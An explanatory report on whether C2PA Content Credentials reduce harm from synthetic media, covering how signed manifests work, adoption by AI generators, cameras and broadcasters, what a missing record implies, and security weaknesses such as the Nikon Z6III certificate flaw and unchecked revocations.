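# Whether cryptographic provenance metadata reduces harm from synthetic media

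## How signed provenance metadata works and how it could reduce harm

Provenance metadata is information attached to a media file about where the file came from and how it changed afterwards. Most such metadata is plain text that anyone can rewrite. A newer kind is cryptographically signed, so software can detect tampering with the record. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a non-profit standards body hosted by the Linux Foundation. Records that follow the standard are known publicly as Content Credentials, and cameras, editing programs and AI generators can attach them to images, video, audio and documents.

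Supporters hope that these records will limit a wide range of harms from synthetic media, meaning pictures, video and sound that a generative AI model has made or altered. *Content Credentials*, a January 2025 U.S. Department of Defense paper from the National Security Agency and partner agencies, warns that synthetic media can be used in cyber attacks, in crime against organisations and to manipulate what people believe. Signed metadata could reduce these harms only through several steps, some technical and some social. The technical steps are easiest to see by following a single picture.

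### From camera to viewer

When a press photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports the C2PA standard, the camera writes several statements about the file at the moment of capture. The standard calls these statements assertions, and the C2PA (2026) specification uses a similar example to explain them. One assertion might give the make of the camera and the GPS location, and another might hold a thumbnail. The standard requires an assertion about actions, which here contains the entry "created" and a code meaning that the source was a capture device.

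The other required assertion ties the record to the picture through a link called a hard binding. The camera runs the file's bytes through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a number of fixed length. The calculation skips the space reserved for the record, since a hash cannot cover the block that contains it. SHA2-256, one of the hash functions the standard permits, produces a 256-bit number. Changing one pixel changes the number, and the chance that an unrelated file would produce the same one is about 1 in 10^77.

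Next the camera creates a summary called the claim, which contains a hash of every assertion, including the assertion that holds the picture's hash. The camera then signs the claim with a private key, a secret number stored in the device. Anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that the private key produced the signature. The signature therefore protects the assertions and the picture as well as the claim. If someone alters the picture, its hash no longer matches the one in the assertion. If they change the assertion to fit, its hash no longer matches the one in the claim, and if they change the claim, the signature is no longer valid. The assertions, claim and signature together make up the manifest, also called a Content Credential, which the camera embeds in the file.

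A signature from an unknown key proves very little, because anyone can generate a key. So the camera's maker obtains a certificate from an outside organisation that vouches for the holder of the key. C2PA (2025) defended this design by pointing out that web browsers check websites with the same technology. C2PA maintains a trust list of the authorities whose certificates should count. Since version 2.0 of the standard, from January 2024, that list has covered certificates for hardware and software. The signature on the flood picture therefore points to a camera and not to the photographer, unless she adds her identity through a separate extension. Certificates also expire, so a manifest can include a time-stamp from another outside authority as evidence that it existed while the certificate was valid. An offline camera can't fetch a time-stamp, but software can add one later if the certificate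 hasn't expired.

The photographer sends the file to her newspaper, where an editor crops it. Cropping changes the bytes, so the camera's hash no longer matches. An editing program that supports the standard therefore checks the camera's manifest and writes a second one. The new manifest starts with the action "opened" and a reference to the original file as its parent, followed by the crop, a hash of the new bytes and a signature made with the editing program's own key. The old manifest stays in the file. When an editor combines several pictures, each becomes an "ingredient" with its own history. An editor can also redact certain assertions, such as the location, and the new claim records the redaction.

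A reader who receives only the cropped picture cannot recompute the camera's hash, because that requires the original bytes. According to C2PA's explainer for the standard, the editing program validates an ingredient when it imports it, and later viewers see a record of that validation. What the reader knows about the moment of capture therefore depends on the editing program having validated the ingredient and recorded the result faithfully. Apple (2026) made this a main complaint when it introduced a rival system, Reference Image, which certifies what an iPhone's sensor captured. It argued that the viewer would not notice a compromise anywhere in the editing chain. Apple was promoting its own product, but it is right on this point. It also claimed that C2PA-based systems attach metadata only after capture. That is harder to reconcile with Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, which describes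 a signature that the camera applies at the moment of capture, though Apple may have been referring to processing inside the camera.

If the editor had used a program that does not support the standard, no manifest would mention the crop. If someone then opened the file in a supporting program and saved it again, the file could have a valid signature despite the gap in its provenance. According to C2PA, the new signer would implicitly vouch for the crop along with everything else.

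Finally, a reader opens the published picture in a validator, which may be a website, a browser feature or part of a social media app. The validator recomputes the picture's hash and compares it with the one in the newest manifest, checks the signature on the claim, and looks up the certificate's issuer on the trust list. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes three results a reader might see. "Valid" means that the signature and the binding hold, though the signer may not be on the trust list. "Trusted" means that the signer is also on the list. "No Content Credentials found" covers both files that never had a manifest and files that lost one, and the validator cannot distinguish between them.

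Older metadata offers none of these checks. Cameras write Exif data, such as the date and exposure, and news organisations use IPTC fields for captions and credits. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) note in the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* that anyone can easily manipulate this data because no signature protects it. Someone could change the date of an old flood picture to this morning and leave no trace. If the date were inside a manifest, the same change would cause a hash mismatch, which is a good reason for the standard to let manifests carry Exif and IPTC fields. The signature doesn't ensure that the date is correct, since a camera with its clock set wrong will sign the wrong date.

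Software can easily drop the part of the file that holds all of this information, so the standard also provides for soft bindings, which link the content itself to a manifest. These can be invisible watermarks or fingerprints, and they can survive re-encoding, which a hard binding by design cannot. An invisible watermark is a signal hidden in the pixels or sound that a detector can read but people do not notice. It holds very little data, typically an identifier that leads to a copy of the manifest in an online repository. A fingerprint adds nothing to the file. Software computes a compact description of the content and searches a database for a match, much as a music app recognises a song from a short sample. Fingerprint matches are approximate, so C2PA recommends that a person review the manifest the search finds. Both methods can fail, and watermarks in particular are a target for people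 who deliberately try to defeat them.

### Provenance, authenticity and truth

People who discuss Content Credentials often confuse provenance, authenticity and truth. Provenance is a file's history. A file is authentic if it shows what it purports to show. Truth is a property of claims about the world, including claims people make with pictures. A manifest records provenance, and any help it gives in judging authenticity or truth is indirect.

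Suppose the flood picture dates from 2019, and somebody posts it today with the caption "the city centre this morning". The provenance record is valid and the photograph does show a flooded street, but the false caption makes the post misleading. A validator would still report a trusted credential. The record might help, because the capture date contradicts the caption, but only if a reader looks for the date and notices the contradiction. A green tick would make matters worse if she took it to cover the whole post.

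Whether a picture is authentic depends partly on how it is presented. Suppose a newspaper publishes a picture of how a levee gives way, with a manifest and caption that label it as AI-generated. The picture doesn't record a real scene, but it is presented as an illustration, so it is authentic as one, and what it conveys is true if levees do fail that way. If someone removed the label and presented the same picture as a news photograph, it would be a fake. Provenance metadata can help here because a record of AI origin limits what the picture can be passed off as.

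A harder case is a real camera pointed at a screen. The manifest would correctly record that a camera captured the image, but a viewer could still think the camera had been at the scene shown. Sony advertises a check on whether the subject is three-dimensional for this reason, though a scene staged with actors would pass it.

C2PA's explainer states that a file's recorded history does not by itself establish whether what the file shows is accurate. Young and colleagues add that trust in the content depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer. The C2PA specification defines "authenticity" as a set of facts that software can cryptographically verify as free of tampering, which is closer to what "integrity" means in ordinary English. A reader who sees "authenticity" beside a news picture will probably take it to mean more than that.

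### Two jobs for one standard

The idea of certifying media at capture predates the current wave of generative AI. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, recalls that the human rights organisation WITNESS and its partner the Guardian Project began building tools for trustworthy capture about fifteen years ago to defend genuine evidence against denial, when people were dismissing real footage from Syria and elsewhere as falsified. Researchers now call the benefit a person gains from such denials the liar's dividend. Good synthetic media increases it by making "that's AI" a plausible claim about nearly anything.

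Adobe launched the Content Authenticity Initiative in 2019, and Project Origin brought Microsoft together with news organisations that wanted audiences to be able to check where a report came from. C2PA started in early 2021 (C2PA, 2026) and published version 1.0 of its specification that December. In the introduction, C2PA used authorship as its example of what a creator might want to record. Version 2.0 moved the focus from people to the devices and programs that sign, and version 2.3, dated January 2026, added live video. Version 2.4 is the current version as of July 2026.

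The standard also discloses that AI made or altered a file, which Young and colleagues describe as an expansion of a technology that began with certifying authentic media. A field in the manifest records the type of source, and C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) lists the main types: a model generated the file, AI enhanced it, a device captured it, or a human edited it. According to C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026), a generator can also name the model and record the prompt, and an editing program can mark which region of a picture AI changed. The same paper explains that when a person retouches an AI image by hand, the newest manifest lists only the human edits, and the AI origin appears in the parent's manifest, one step back. A validator that displays only the latest step would not show the AI origin.

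The same file format can certify that a camera captured an image or disclose that AI generated it, but these two uses depend on different people. A photographer who wants people to believe her flood picture has good reason to attach a credential and keep it there. Governments have a similar incentive. In October 2026, Government Communications' *Content Credentials* announced a British trial in which the records help people check that a post came from an official source. Someone who wants a fake flood picture to pass as real has good reason to leave the credential off or remove it. That person's picture will carry a disclosure of AI origin only if the maker of the generator attaches the record automatically and the deceiver cannot or does not bother to remove it.

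Certifying pictures at capture exposes fakes only indirectly, by making their lack of a credential stand out. This will not work while most genuine pictures lack one too. But certification can defend the pictures that do have a credential, even if few others have one.

### The argument in six premises

Provenance metadata reduces harm if adding it to detection software, fact-checking and other existing measures makes synthetic media less harmful than it would be with those measures alone. The number of credentials in circulation is therefore a poor measure of success. Labeling a cartoon that nobody took for a photograph does not reduce harm, and neither does a policy that pushes a forger from a generator that attaches records to one that does not, if the forgery then does the same damage. The metadata can also increase harm, for example if people stop believing genuine pictures that have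 no credential.

The case for thinking that H₁ is lower, by enough to matter, can be put as an argument with six premises:

1. Cameras, editing programs and AI generators attach records to the media that matters.
2. The records are reliable: when a validator reports a trusted credential, the history in it is correct.
3. Platforms keep the records when people share files, and display them.
4. Viewers interpret what they see correctly, including when they see no record.
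5. The harm in question depends on what viewers believe about where the media came from.
6. The harm avoided is worth the costs, including any harm that the system itself causes.

The first five premises must all hold for the records to avert harm. If each is given a probability, assuming the ones before it hold, the share of harm averted is roughly the product of the five. If each probability were 80 per cent, the records would avert about a third of the harm, since 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. If only 5 per cent of the harmful items carried a record and the other four probabilities stayed at 80 per cent, the records would avert about 2 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the model leaves out deterrence and any harm from misleading records. But because the probabilities multiply, a strong result on one premise, such as flawless cryptography, cannot make up for a weak one elsewhere.

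The main evidence against the premise that people and tools attach records would be surveys that find few of them on media in circulation, or popular generators that produce files without them. The standard is voluntary. Paquin (2025), in *Where are you from*, compares a credential to a clothing label, which someone can remove, omit or fake. The total number of records matters less than whether the right items carry them, since a record on every advertising image would do little about a forged video of a minister.

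Security researchers can test the reliability of signed provenance metadata by looking for files that validate as trusted despite a false history, whether because of a stolen key, a careless signer or a flaw in the specification. Golaszewski (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, concluded that C2PA "should not yet be relied upon for high-stakes uses", including journalism and legal evidence, although C2PA itself recommends the technology for both.

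Anyone can test whether a platform keeps credentials by uploading a file that has one and checking whether the posted copy still has it intact. C2PA concedes that platforms that don't support the standard may routinely remove or corrupt credentials, often just by resizing a picture. A platform can also keep the credential but show no notice of it, or put the notice three taps away, which for the viewer is much the same as losing it.

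How viewers interpret labels needs to be tested in experiments on people. The argument would be weaker if labels led viewers to reject true content, or if labels on some AI images led viewers to assume that everything without a label was real, an inference known as implied authenticity. Young and colleagues also warn of "reversal" attacks, which exploit the signals to make authentic media look synthetic or synthetic media look authentic. C2PA's advice on media without credentials is inconsistent. In its explainer, C2PA answers "Maybe" when asked whether to distrust such media and warns against making assumptions on that basis alone, but in its deployment guidance it tells readers to treat such content cautiously.

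The case for provenance metadata assumes that synthetic media does harm by deceiving people. This assumption is easy to miss because the standard examples are all deceptions. A fake recording of a candidate does damage by fooling voters, so a record of its origin could in principle undo some of that damage. But a sexual image made from a schoolgirl's photograph humiliates her even if every viewer knows that a model produced it. If a large part of the harm from synthetic media is of this kind, any provenance system could achieve less, however well it worked.

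Signed provenance metadata costs companies money to implement, but its more serious drawbacks affect people. A signed record of time, place and device can endanger a photographer who works under a hostile government. In an example from C2PA's explainer, a human rights organisation redacts a witness's details before passing on footage of police violence. People whose equipment doesn't support the metadata may find that others doubt their genuine pictures. Kaye and Dixon observe in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* that the absence of C2PA metadata alone can lower trust in content. Evidence of exposed sources, or of honest work mistakenly labelled as AI, would count against the metadata.

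The argument seems to require too much for some uses, since the metadata could help even if several premises fail for the general public. For example, a newspaper can require its freelancers to use signing cameras, receive the files directly and have a trained editor read the manifests before publication. The newspaper then controls how the metadata is attached, transmitted and interpreted, and its readers benefit without seeing a label. The records would still have to be reliable, and the harm at stake would have to come from deceptive pictures. This is a much narrower claim than the one usually made for Content Credentials, which concerns members of the public looking at pictures on their phones.

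## How much media carries a credential, and what a missing one means

The argument first assumes that cameras, editing programs and AI generators attach records to the media that matters. As of December 2026, most of the best-known generators attach Content Credentials to at least some of their output. Few cameras and phones attach them, and anyone who wants an unmarked fake can still make one for free. There seems to be no sound public estimate of the share of circulating images that carry a credential, so most of the evidence is about which products attach them.

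### AI generators

The table shows what seven well-known companies attach to the output of their generators.

| Company | Content Credentials | Other marks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT images, since February 2024 | SynthID watermark |
| Google | Gemini images, since August 2025 | SynthID watermark |
| Adobe | Firefly, since March 2023 | Visible label |
| Microsoft | Designer and Bing Image Creator, since September 2023 | None known |
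| Meta | Muse agent, since November 2026 | Visible label, invisible watermark, metadata |
| Midjourney | None known | Unsigned metadata |
| xAI | Grok Imagine, since April 2026 | Unsigned metadata |

SynthID is Google's invisible watermark. 9to5Mac reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had adopted it for generated images, so two of the most popular generators now combine a signed record with a watermark. Apple also uses SynthID for AI-generated photos in iOS 27, according to TechTrendsKE's *Apple Adopts SynthID to Label AI-Generated Photos in iOS 27* (2026). A late-2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, lists Meta's other marks. The institute found no marks on xAI's images, but researchers who inspected the files that year found plain metadata. The institute mostly cites company announcements, and xAI may not have made one. Midjourney is missing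 from public lists of companies that attach Content Credentials, though it could have started attaching them without announcing it.

A validator reports a credential as "trusted" only if the signer's certificate is covered by a trust list the validator uses. At the end of 2025 C2PA replaced its interim trust list with a new one, linked to a programme that checks whether products conform to the standard. OpenAI and Google have certificates on the new list. Adobe's and Microsoft's generators still rely on the interim list, and xAI's certificate is on neither list. Although Adobe helped to found C2PA, a validator that uses only the new list may therefore report an image from Adobe's Firefly as "valid" but not "trusted".

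*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, March 2025, later revised) reports the most systematic count, based on tests of 50 widely used image generators. Ten belonged to companies that run their own models, 30 were apps and websites from the top results for "AI image generation" in Google Search and Apple's App Store, and ten were on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The researchers made at least two images with each generator, one of a PhD student and one of Donald Trump in a McDonald's, or of a flood on the river Maas if the generator refused to draw Trump. They then read the files' metadata, ran C2PA's verification tool and two public watermark detectors on them, and searched the generators' documentation and code for mentions of marking.

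A study of 50 generators found a machine-readable mark of some kind in 19 of them, or 38 per cent. Only five, or 10 per cent, used the C2PA standard: ChatGPT, Firefly, Runway, Bing Image Creator and Mistral's Le Chat. Nine generators, or 18 per cent, put a visible label on the picture, but five of those let users avoid or remove it, in some cases by paying. The paper's summary excludes those five and so gives 8 per cent for visible labelling.

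The summary also describes the 38 per cent as having "adequate" watermarking, which is generous. Six of the 19 relied on unsigned metadata alone, which the researchers call easy to remove, and another five marked only some of the images tested. But the survey gives ChatGPT and an obscure phone app equal weight. If people make most of their images with a few large generators, the share of AI images marked when generated could be far higher than 38 per cent. The researchers may also have missed watermarks that companies had not disclosed.

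Marking depended heavily on who ran the generator. Eight of the ten companies with their own models marked their images, compared with six of the 15 apps that openly used another company's model, three of the 15 that did not say whose model they used, and two of the ten on Hugging Face. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that large companies mark their output partly out of self-interest, since many of them also run social networks or search engines and do not want unidentified AI images filling these or their own training data. A small app maker has no such reason, and its customers may prefer pictures that nobody can identify as artificial.

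Adoption has grown quickly since the 2025 survey. Three of the ten companies with their own models used C2PA then, and Google, Ideogram and xAI have since brought the total to at least six. Of about thirty AI services known to attach Content Credentials, roughly a dozen started in August 2026 or later, among them Anthropic's Claude, the music generator Suno and the Chinese video generator Kling. The likely reason is EU law, which has required generators to mark their output since 2 August 2026, with four months' grace for systems already on the market (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026, *Drowning in AI Slop*). A repeat of the survey would almost certainly find more marking, at least among the large companies.

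A file may lack a credential even when the company that produced it says it attaches them. When OpenAI launched the video generator Sora 2 in 2025, it said that all Sora videos embed C2PA metadata. A user who checked downloaded videos with C2PA's tools found the metadata only in versions without a visible watermark, which only subscribers to the most expensive plan could download at the time. Everyone else's downloads had the watermark but no credential. This was one person's test of one download method, and OpenAI may have changed its practice since.

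A mark can also disappear when one company offers another's model. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, which publish some of the most widely used image models, both build invisible watermarks into some of their software. But Rijsbosch and colleagues found no mark in any of the images they generated when they ran five popular models, including models from both developers, through Hugging Face's built-in image tool. The developers had put the watermarking in the software around the model, so whoever ran the model could leave it out.

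### Cameras, phones and newsrooms

Leica released the first camera with Content Credentials, the M11-P, in October 2023. Sony added them to two of its professional cameras in March 2024 and has since extended them to about ten more. Canon followed with the EOS R1 and R5 Mark II in July 2025. Nikon added them to the Z6III that August, but withdrew the service within days because of a security flaw. None of these makers' cameras had passed C2PA's conformance programme by mid-2026, so, as with Adobe's, it is uncertain whether their credentials will be trusted.

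Professional photographers have a direct reason to want this feature, because some have been wrongly accused of using AI. Digital Camera World's *Thank you, Sony! Camera Verify combats fake photos with 3D image authentication* welcomed Sony's verification service partly for that reason. But professional cameras take only a tiny fraction of the world's pictures, so the share of genuine images that carry a credential depends almost entirely on phones.

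Among phone makers, Google has done the most to attach credentials to photos. According to Particle.news' *Pixel 10 Embeds C2PA Content Credentials to Prove Photos’ Origins*, the Pixel 10's camera app signs every JPEG automatically, even offline. Google has since extended this to the Pixel 8 and later models, and the Chinese maker Vivo has adopted the C2PA standard for its X300 and X500 phones. Samsung announced support for Content Credentials with the Galaxy S25 in January 2025, but it attaches them to pictures edited with its AI tools. This discloses the use of AI but does not certify ordinary photographs.

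Apple has not adopted the C2PA standard for its cameras. gen-ai.news' *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What’s Real* (2026), a summary of an October article on the photography site PetaPixel, counts Apple among the companies engaging with the problem but discusses its use of Content Credentials only hypothetically. In September, Apple announced a rival system called Reference Image. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) describes it as a move away from C2PA, and Apple itself signs each finished picture.

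Reference Image will probably add little to coverage for some time. Apple offers it only on the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. Gregory explains that the photographer must choose a special mode, which restarts the camera in a state where it cannot process the pixels. The phone stores the result as a "digital negative", which becomes usable as a Reference Image only after the photographer chooses to send it to Apple's servers to "develop". Gregory considers this the most reliable method yet for showing what a sensor captured, and the extra steps may be well worth taking for a photographer documenting a war crime. But hardly anyone will take them for a picture of a flooded street that later turns out to be important. Google's decision to sign every photo by default matters more for coverage than the strength of Apple's signature.

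News organisations also need the record to survive their own production systems. Kodera (2026) describes gaps in these systems in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, a Japanese report on a provenance summit in Tokyo that October. Sony released the first camcorder with C2PA support, the PXW-Z300, in 2025, and more of the photographs that reach broadcasters now have credentials. Adobe's video editor supports the standard, but the specialised programs that newsrooms use to edit bulletins do not. Broadcasters would also have to upgrade their video servers, encoders and archives. Kodera recommends, among other things, that they measure how many credentials survive production, and argues that the purpose of the technology has changed from exposing fakes to deciding how to sign what is real.

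Several public bodies have started to sign their own material. The US Department of Defense's media service began in August 2024 and France Télévisions in September 2025. Ukraine's public broadcaster, Suspilne, followed in July 2026, using a certificate on C2PA's current trust list, and the Austrian parliament signed up its video library that September. Britain's Government Communications was more tentative, announcing its October 2026 trial as a test lasting a few weeks on "some of our digital content". To check a post from the trial, people must use a separate tool, such as Adobe's Inspect website.

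An unsigned fake Suspilne video would look suspicious only to a viewer who knew that Suspilne signs all its videos. No broadcaster can assure viewers that it signs everything while its own editing software removes the provenance records.

### Choosing a tool that leaves no mark

People who mean to deceive can choose a generator that doesn't mark its images, and the 2025 survey suggests that such generators are easy to find. Of the 30 apps and websites that Rijsbosch and colleagues took from the top search results, 21 left no machine-readable mark that they could find, and only two attached a Content Credential. At that time, somebody who searched an app store for "AI image generation" would probably have got an unmarked picture without meaning to.

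The legal duty may force some of these apps to change, but open-weight models are a harder problem. Their developers publish the trained model, so anyone can download it and run it at home. Whoever runs the model also controls the software that would attach a record, and can leave the record out. The necessary hardware is also getting cheaper. In October 2026, gen-ai.news reported that Black Forest Labs had released FLUX 3 Image Klein, an open-weight model that runs on a consumer graphics card with 8 GB of memory. Rijsbosch and colleagues had predicted that smaller models would make it easier to produce images at home and that protecting society from malicious users would be "extremely difficult".

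They also found it reassuring that the largest providers already marked their images, which supports a reasonable reply to the objection. Many misleading images come from people who are not trying very hard to deceive anyone. Someone might ask ChatGPT for a picture of a shark in a flooded airport and post it as a joke, only for a stranger to repost it as news. Its creator had no reason to look for an unmarked generator, so the picture had a credential when it was made. Even some people who do want to deceive will use whatever app is already on their phone.

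The strength of the reply depends on the share of misleading images that come from mainstream tools, for which there appears to be no published figure. The nearest evidence is a study by Chrysidis and colleagues, described by Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, of five years of posts on X with community notes, which are corrections that users write and rate. About 11 per cent of the notes referred to AI generation, but only 1 per cent of the posts mentioned AI in their captions. People who post misleading AI images therefore seldom disclose that they used AI, which is a good argument for attaching records automatically. But the notes don't identify the generator, so it is unclear from the study how many of those images would have had a record.

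Researchers could run the large generators' watermark detectors on images that fact-checkers have already identified as AI-made. The share with a detected watermark would be a rough minimum for the share made with mainstream tools. The true share would be higher because some watermarks do not survive editing. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google restricted access to its image detector in late 2025, which may help explain why such a study is hard to find.

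Even a good estimate might not remain accurate for long. If credentials start to have consequences, such as a prominent label or a smaller audience, some users will move to generators that do not attach them. Those who switch will probably be people who earn money from things like fake disaster footage, rather than people making jokes, and they need to learn how only once. Credentials attached by generators therefore can't be relied on to expose determined deceivers. They could still limit some of the confusion caused by everyone else, but that is a smaller benefit than campaigners usually promise.

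### What viewers can infer from a missing record

Most images that people see have no provenance record, so it matters what they should conclude when one is missing. Suppose a viewer sees 1,000 images, of which 100 are fakes made with AI and 900 are genuine photographs. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

Suppose that 5 per cent of the 900 genuine images have a capture credential and none of the 100 fakes does. Then 855 genuine images and 100 fakes lack one, and the probability that an image without a credential is fake is 100/955, or 10.5 per cent. The probability before checking was 10 per cent, so the viewer learns almost nothing from the check. At this level of coverage, C2PA is right to warn in its explainer against assuming anything from a missing credential alone.

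If 90 per cent of the genuine images have a credential, only 90 lack one, and the probability that an image without a credential is synthetic becomes 100/190, or 53 per cent. Suspecting such an image is now reasonable, but the suspicion is wrong almost half the time, and it falls on 90 genuine photographs.

AI marks have the opposite effect, making an image without a record slightly more likely to be genuine. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 images are fake, half the fakes carry a mark of AI origin, and no genuine image has a credential. The images without a record are then 900 genuine ones and 50 fakes, so the probability that one of them is fake falls from 10 per cent to 50/950, or 5.3 per cent.

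In practice both kinds of record exist at once. Let f be the share of images that are fake, g the share of genuine images with a capture credential, and a the share of fakes with an AI mark. If no image carries the wrong kind of record, the probability that an image with no record is fake is

f(1 − a) / [f(1 − a) + (1 − f)(1 − g)].

This is higher than f when g is greater than a, and lower when a is greater than g. So a missing record is a reason for suspicion only if genuine images carry capture credentials more often than fakes carry AI marks. If the two rates are equal, however high, a missing record is not evidence either way.

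| Genuine images with a capture credential | Fakes with an AI mark | Images with no record | Fakes among them | Probability of a fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 955 | 100 | 10.5% |
| 90% | 0% | 190 | 100 | 52.6% |
| 0% | 50% | 950 | 50 | 5.3% |
| 5% | 50% | 905 | 50 | 5.5% |
| 90% | 50% | 140 | 50 | 35.7% |

The current situation is probably closest to the fourth row, at least when people make the images, because several of the largest generators mark their output by default while most phones sign nothing. But platforms lose many of the credentials when they process images, before viewers see them. If 90 per cent of genuine images started with a credential and platforms removed nine out of ten of those, the probability in the second row would drop from 53 per cent to about 11 per cent, and viewers would be hardly better informed than before.

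The result also depends on how common fakes are. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues cite a June 2025 audit by the non-profit AI Forensics, which found AI content in about a quarter of top search results for common hashtags on Instagram and TikTok. Most AI content is not meant to deceive, so the audit does not measure how common fakes are. But if 250 of the 1,000 images were fake, the first three probabilities in the table would be 26, 77 and 14 per cent.

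What a missing credential means depends on how common credentials are among genuine images of the same kind, so an overall average can mislead. Suppose that 90 per cent of all genuine photographs had credentials, but only 5 per cent of those from a town under bombardment, where people use old phones. A viewer who applied the general figure to a picture from that town would take the missing credential as strong evidence of a fake, when it was almost no evidence. Conversely, if a picture editor knows that a freelancer's camera signs every frame, an unsigned frame is a good reason to call him, even if almost nobody else's camera signs anything.

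Selection causes a similar problem for AI marks. Suppose that 20 of the original 100 fakes are deliberate deceptions made with tools that add no mark, and that the 50 marked fakes all come from the other 80. The 20 deliberate fakes make up 2 per cent of all 1,000 images and 2.1 per cent of the 950 unmarked ones. An unmarked image is therefore slightly more likely than the average image to be a deliberate fake, even though it is only about half as likely to be a fake of any kind.

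## What a valid signature proves

A credential's usefulness depends on the argument's second premise, that the recorded history is correct whenever a validator reports the credential as trusted. Cryptography can guarantee only part of this.

If the photographer's flood picture passes every check, the reader can be confident that somebody used a particular private key to sign its assertions, and that nobody has since changed them or the protected parts of the file. If the issuer is on the trust list, the reader also learns what kind of camera or program the certificate belongs to. Faking this result without the key would require breaking the underlying cryptography, which even C2PA's critics call "battle tested".

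A valid signature alone doesn't prove that a camera photographed a flooded street. That also requires that only the camera's own software used the key, that the software accurately recorded what it did, that the data came from the sensor, and that the lens was pointed at a street and not at a picture of one. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that verifying a signature cannot reveal events that nobody recorded. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) adds that legitimate signers can sign misleading assertions, for example by leaving out a synthetic picture's AI origin to pass it off as real.

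The C2PA specification distinguishes between protecting a statement and vouching for it. If a camera writes a GPS location into the ordinary Exif data and includes that data in the hash, nobody can change the location undetected, but the signer vouches for its accuracy only if the camera also puts it in a signed assertion. Few readers who see a location next to the word "trusted" will know whether the signer vouched for it.

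### Five security goals

Golaszewski and colleagues published the most thorough test of the standard's guarantees in April 2026. Nine of the eleven researchers work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. The others are Edward Zieglar of the US National Security Agency and Neal Krawetz of Hacker Factor, who runs an online photo-forensics service and has been evaluating C2PA since 2021. Their full paper, revised in June, covers version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators and version 0.1 of C2PA's conformance programme. Their shorter summary for policymakers extends the criticism to versions 2.3 and 2.4.

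The researchers formally modelled the signing and time-stamping protocols and analysed them with the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer. This program finds the essentially different ways a protocol can run when an attacker can intercept, replay and invent messages but cannot break the cryptography. If a validator can finish a run by accepting something the signer never agreed to, the analysis should expose it. The researchers also ran example files, including pictures they took with a Google Pixel 10, through several public validators and compared the results.

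The researchers judged the system against five goals. The first two are the only security claims they found in the specification, and they argue that any trustworthy provenance system also needs the other three.

| Goal | What it requires | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | Validators detect tampering with the credential | C2PA |
| Weak file integrity | Validators detect changes to the protected parts of the file | C2PA |
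| Time-stamp agreement | The signing device and the validator agree on the time-stamp | Researchers |
| Validator consistency | Validators with the same version and trust lists reach the same verdict | Researchers |
| Strong file integrity | Validators detect a change to any part of the file | Researchers |

The researchers concluded that C2PA achieves none of the five goals. Its failure on claim integrity is less serious than it sounds. According to the notice for a February 2026 talk by Golaszewski and Krawetz, the standard did make assertions tamper-evident, and signers and validators agreed on the assertions in the formal models. The April conclusion depends on a case in which an attacker can use a signing key. Validators do not have to check whether the issuer has revoked the key's certificate, so they may accept anything the attacker signs, and all five goals then fail.

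C2PA's *Security Considerations* assumes that attackers do not have private keys, though they may try to get them. Claim integrity holds under that assumption. Whether the assumption is safe depends on what happens in practice, and the best-documented evidence comes from a camera whose key apparently never leaked.

### The Nikon Z6III

In late August 2025, Nikon released firmware for its Z6III camera that included a signing service, aimed mainly at media organisations and creators whose work must be highly trustworthy. On 4 September, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the camera could sign a picture containing an image from another camera that had no C2PA certificate, a flaw discovered by the photographer Adam Horshack. Nikon had suspended the service by the next day, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily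 suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025).

Over the following weeks Horshack got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. The signed image was an exact digital copy of the original, not a photograph of a screen, and it passed validation. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explained that the suspension had stopped only new users from installing certificates. Cameras that already had one could keep signing until they next connected to Nikon's online service.

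In the third week of September, Nikon emailed users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued and that pictures signed with them could no longer serve as proof of provenance. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* also reported the decision. The revocation invalidated the credentials of honest early customers as well as those on Horshack's pug picture.

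The revocation made little difference to anyone checking a picture, because the available validators did not look for revoked certificates by default. Heise online's *Photo news* noted that other checking sites still accepted the falsified images. When Horshack forced a validator to check for revocation, it rejected the images. He asked the developers of one widely used tool to make this check automatic, and told PetaPixel that Nikon had done everything it could.

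The problem remained months later, when Golaszewski and colleagues showed one of Horshack's images in two validators that had passed C2PA's conformance programme. Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature as valid and a site called Verifieddit reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation. The researchers date the revocation to November 2025 and say that more than six months had passed, but their document is dated 23 April 2026, less than six months after November. A forced check was already failing in September, so September is more likely, though Nikon may have revoked the certificates in stages. If the revocation was in September, Adobe's tool was still accepting the signature about seven months later.

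The second premise, read strictly, covers only credentials that a validator reports as "trusted", a higher grade than "valid", so the Nikon case does not refute it. But most people who see "valid" beside a picture will not know that there is a higher grade.

Under the specification, validators can miss a revocation. Before signing, a camera or program should get the certificate's current status from its issuer and store the response in the manifest. That response can cover only problems the issuer already knows about. A validator can learn of a later revocation only by querying the issuer online, and the specification makes this query optional because it could reveal to an observer which file somebody is checking. A validator that skips the query only has to record an informational code. This is hard to reconcile with C2PA's *Security Considerations*, which defines a valid file as one whose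 signature has not been revoked.

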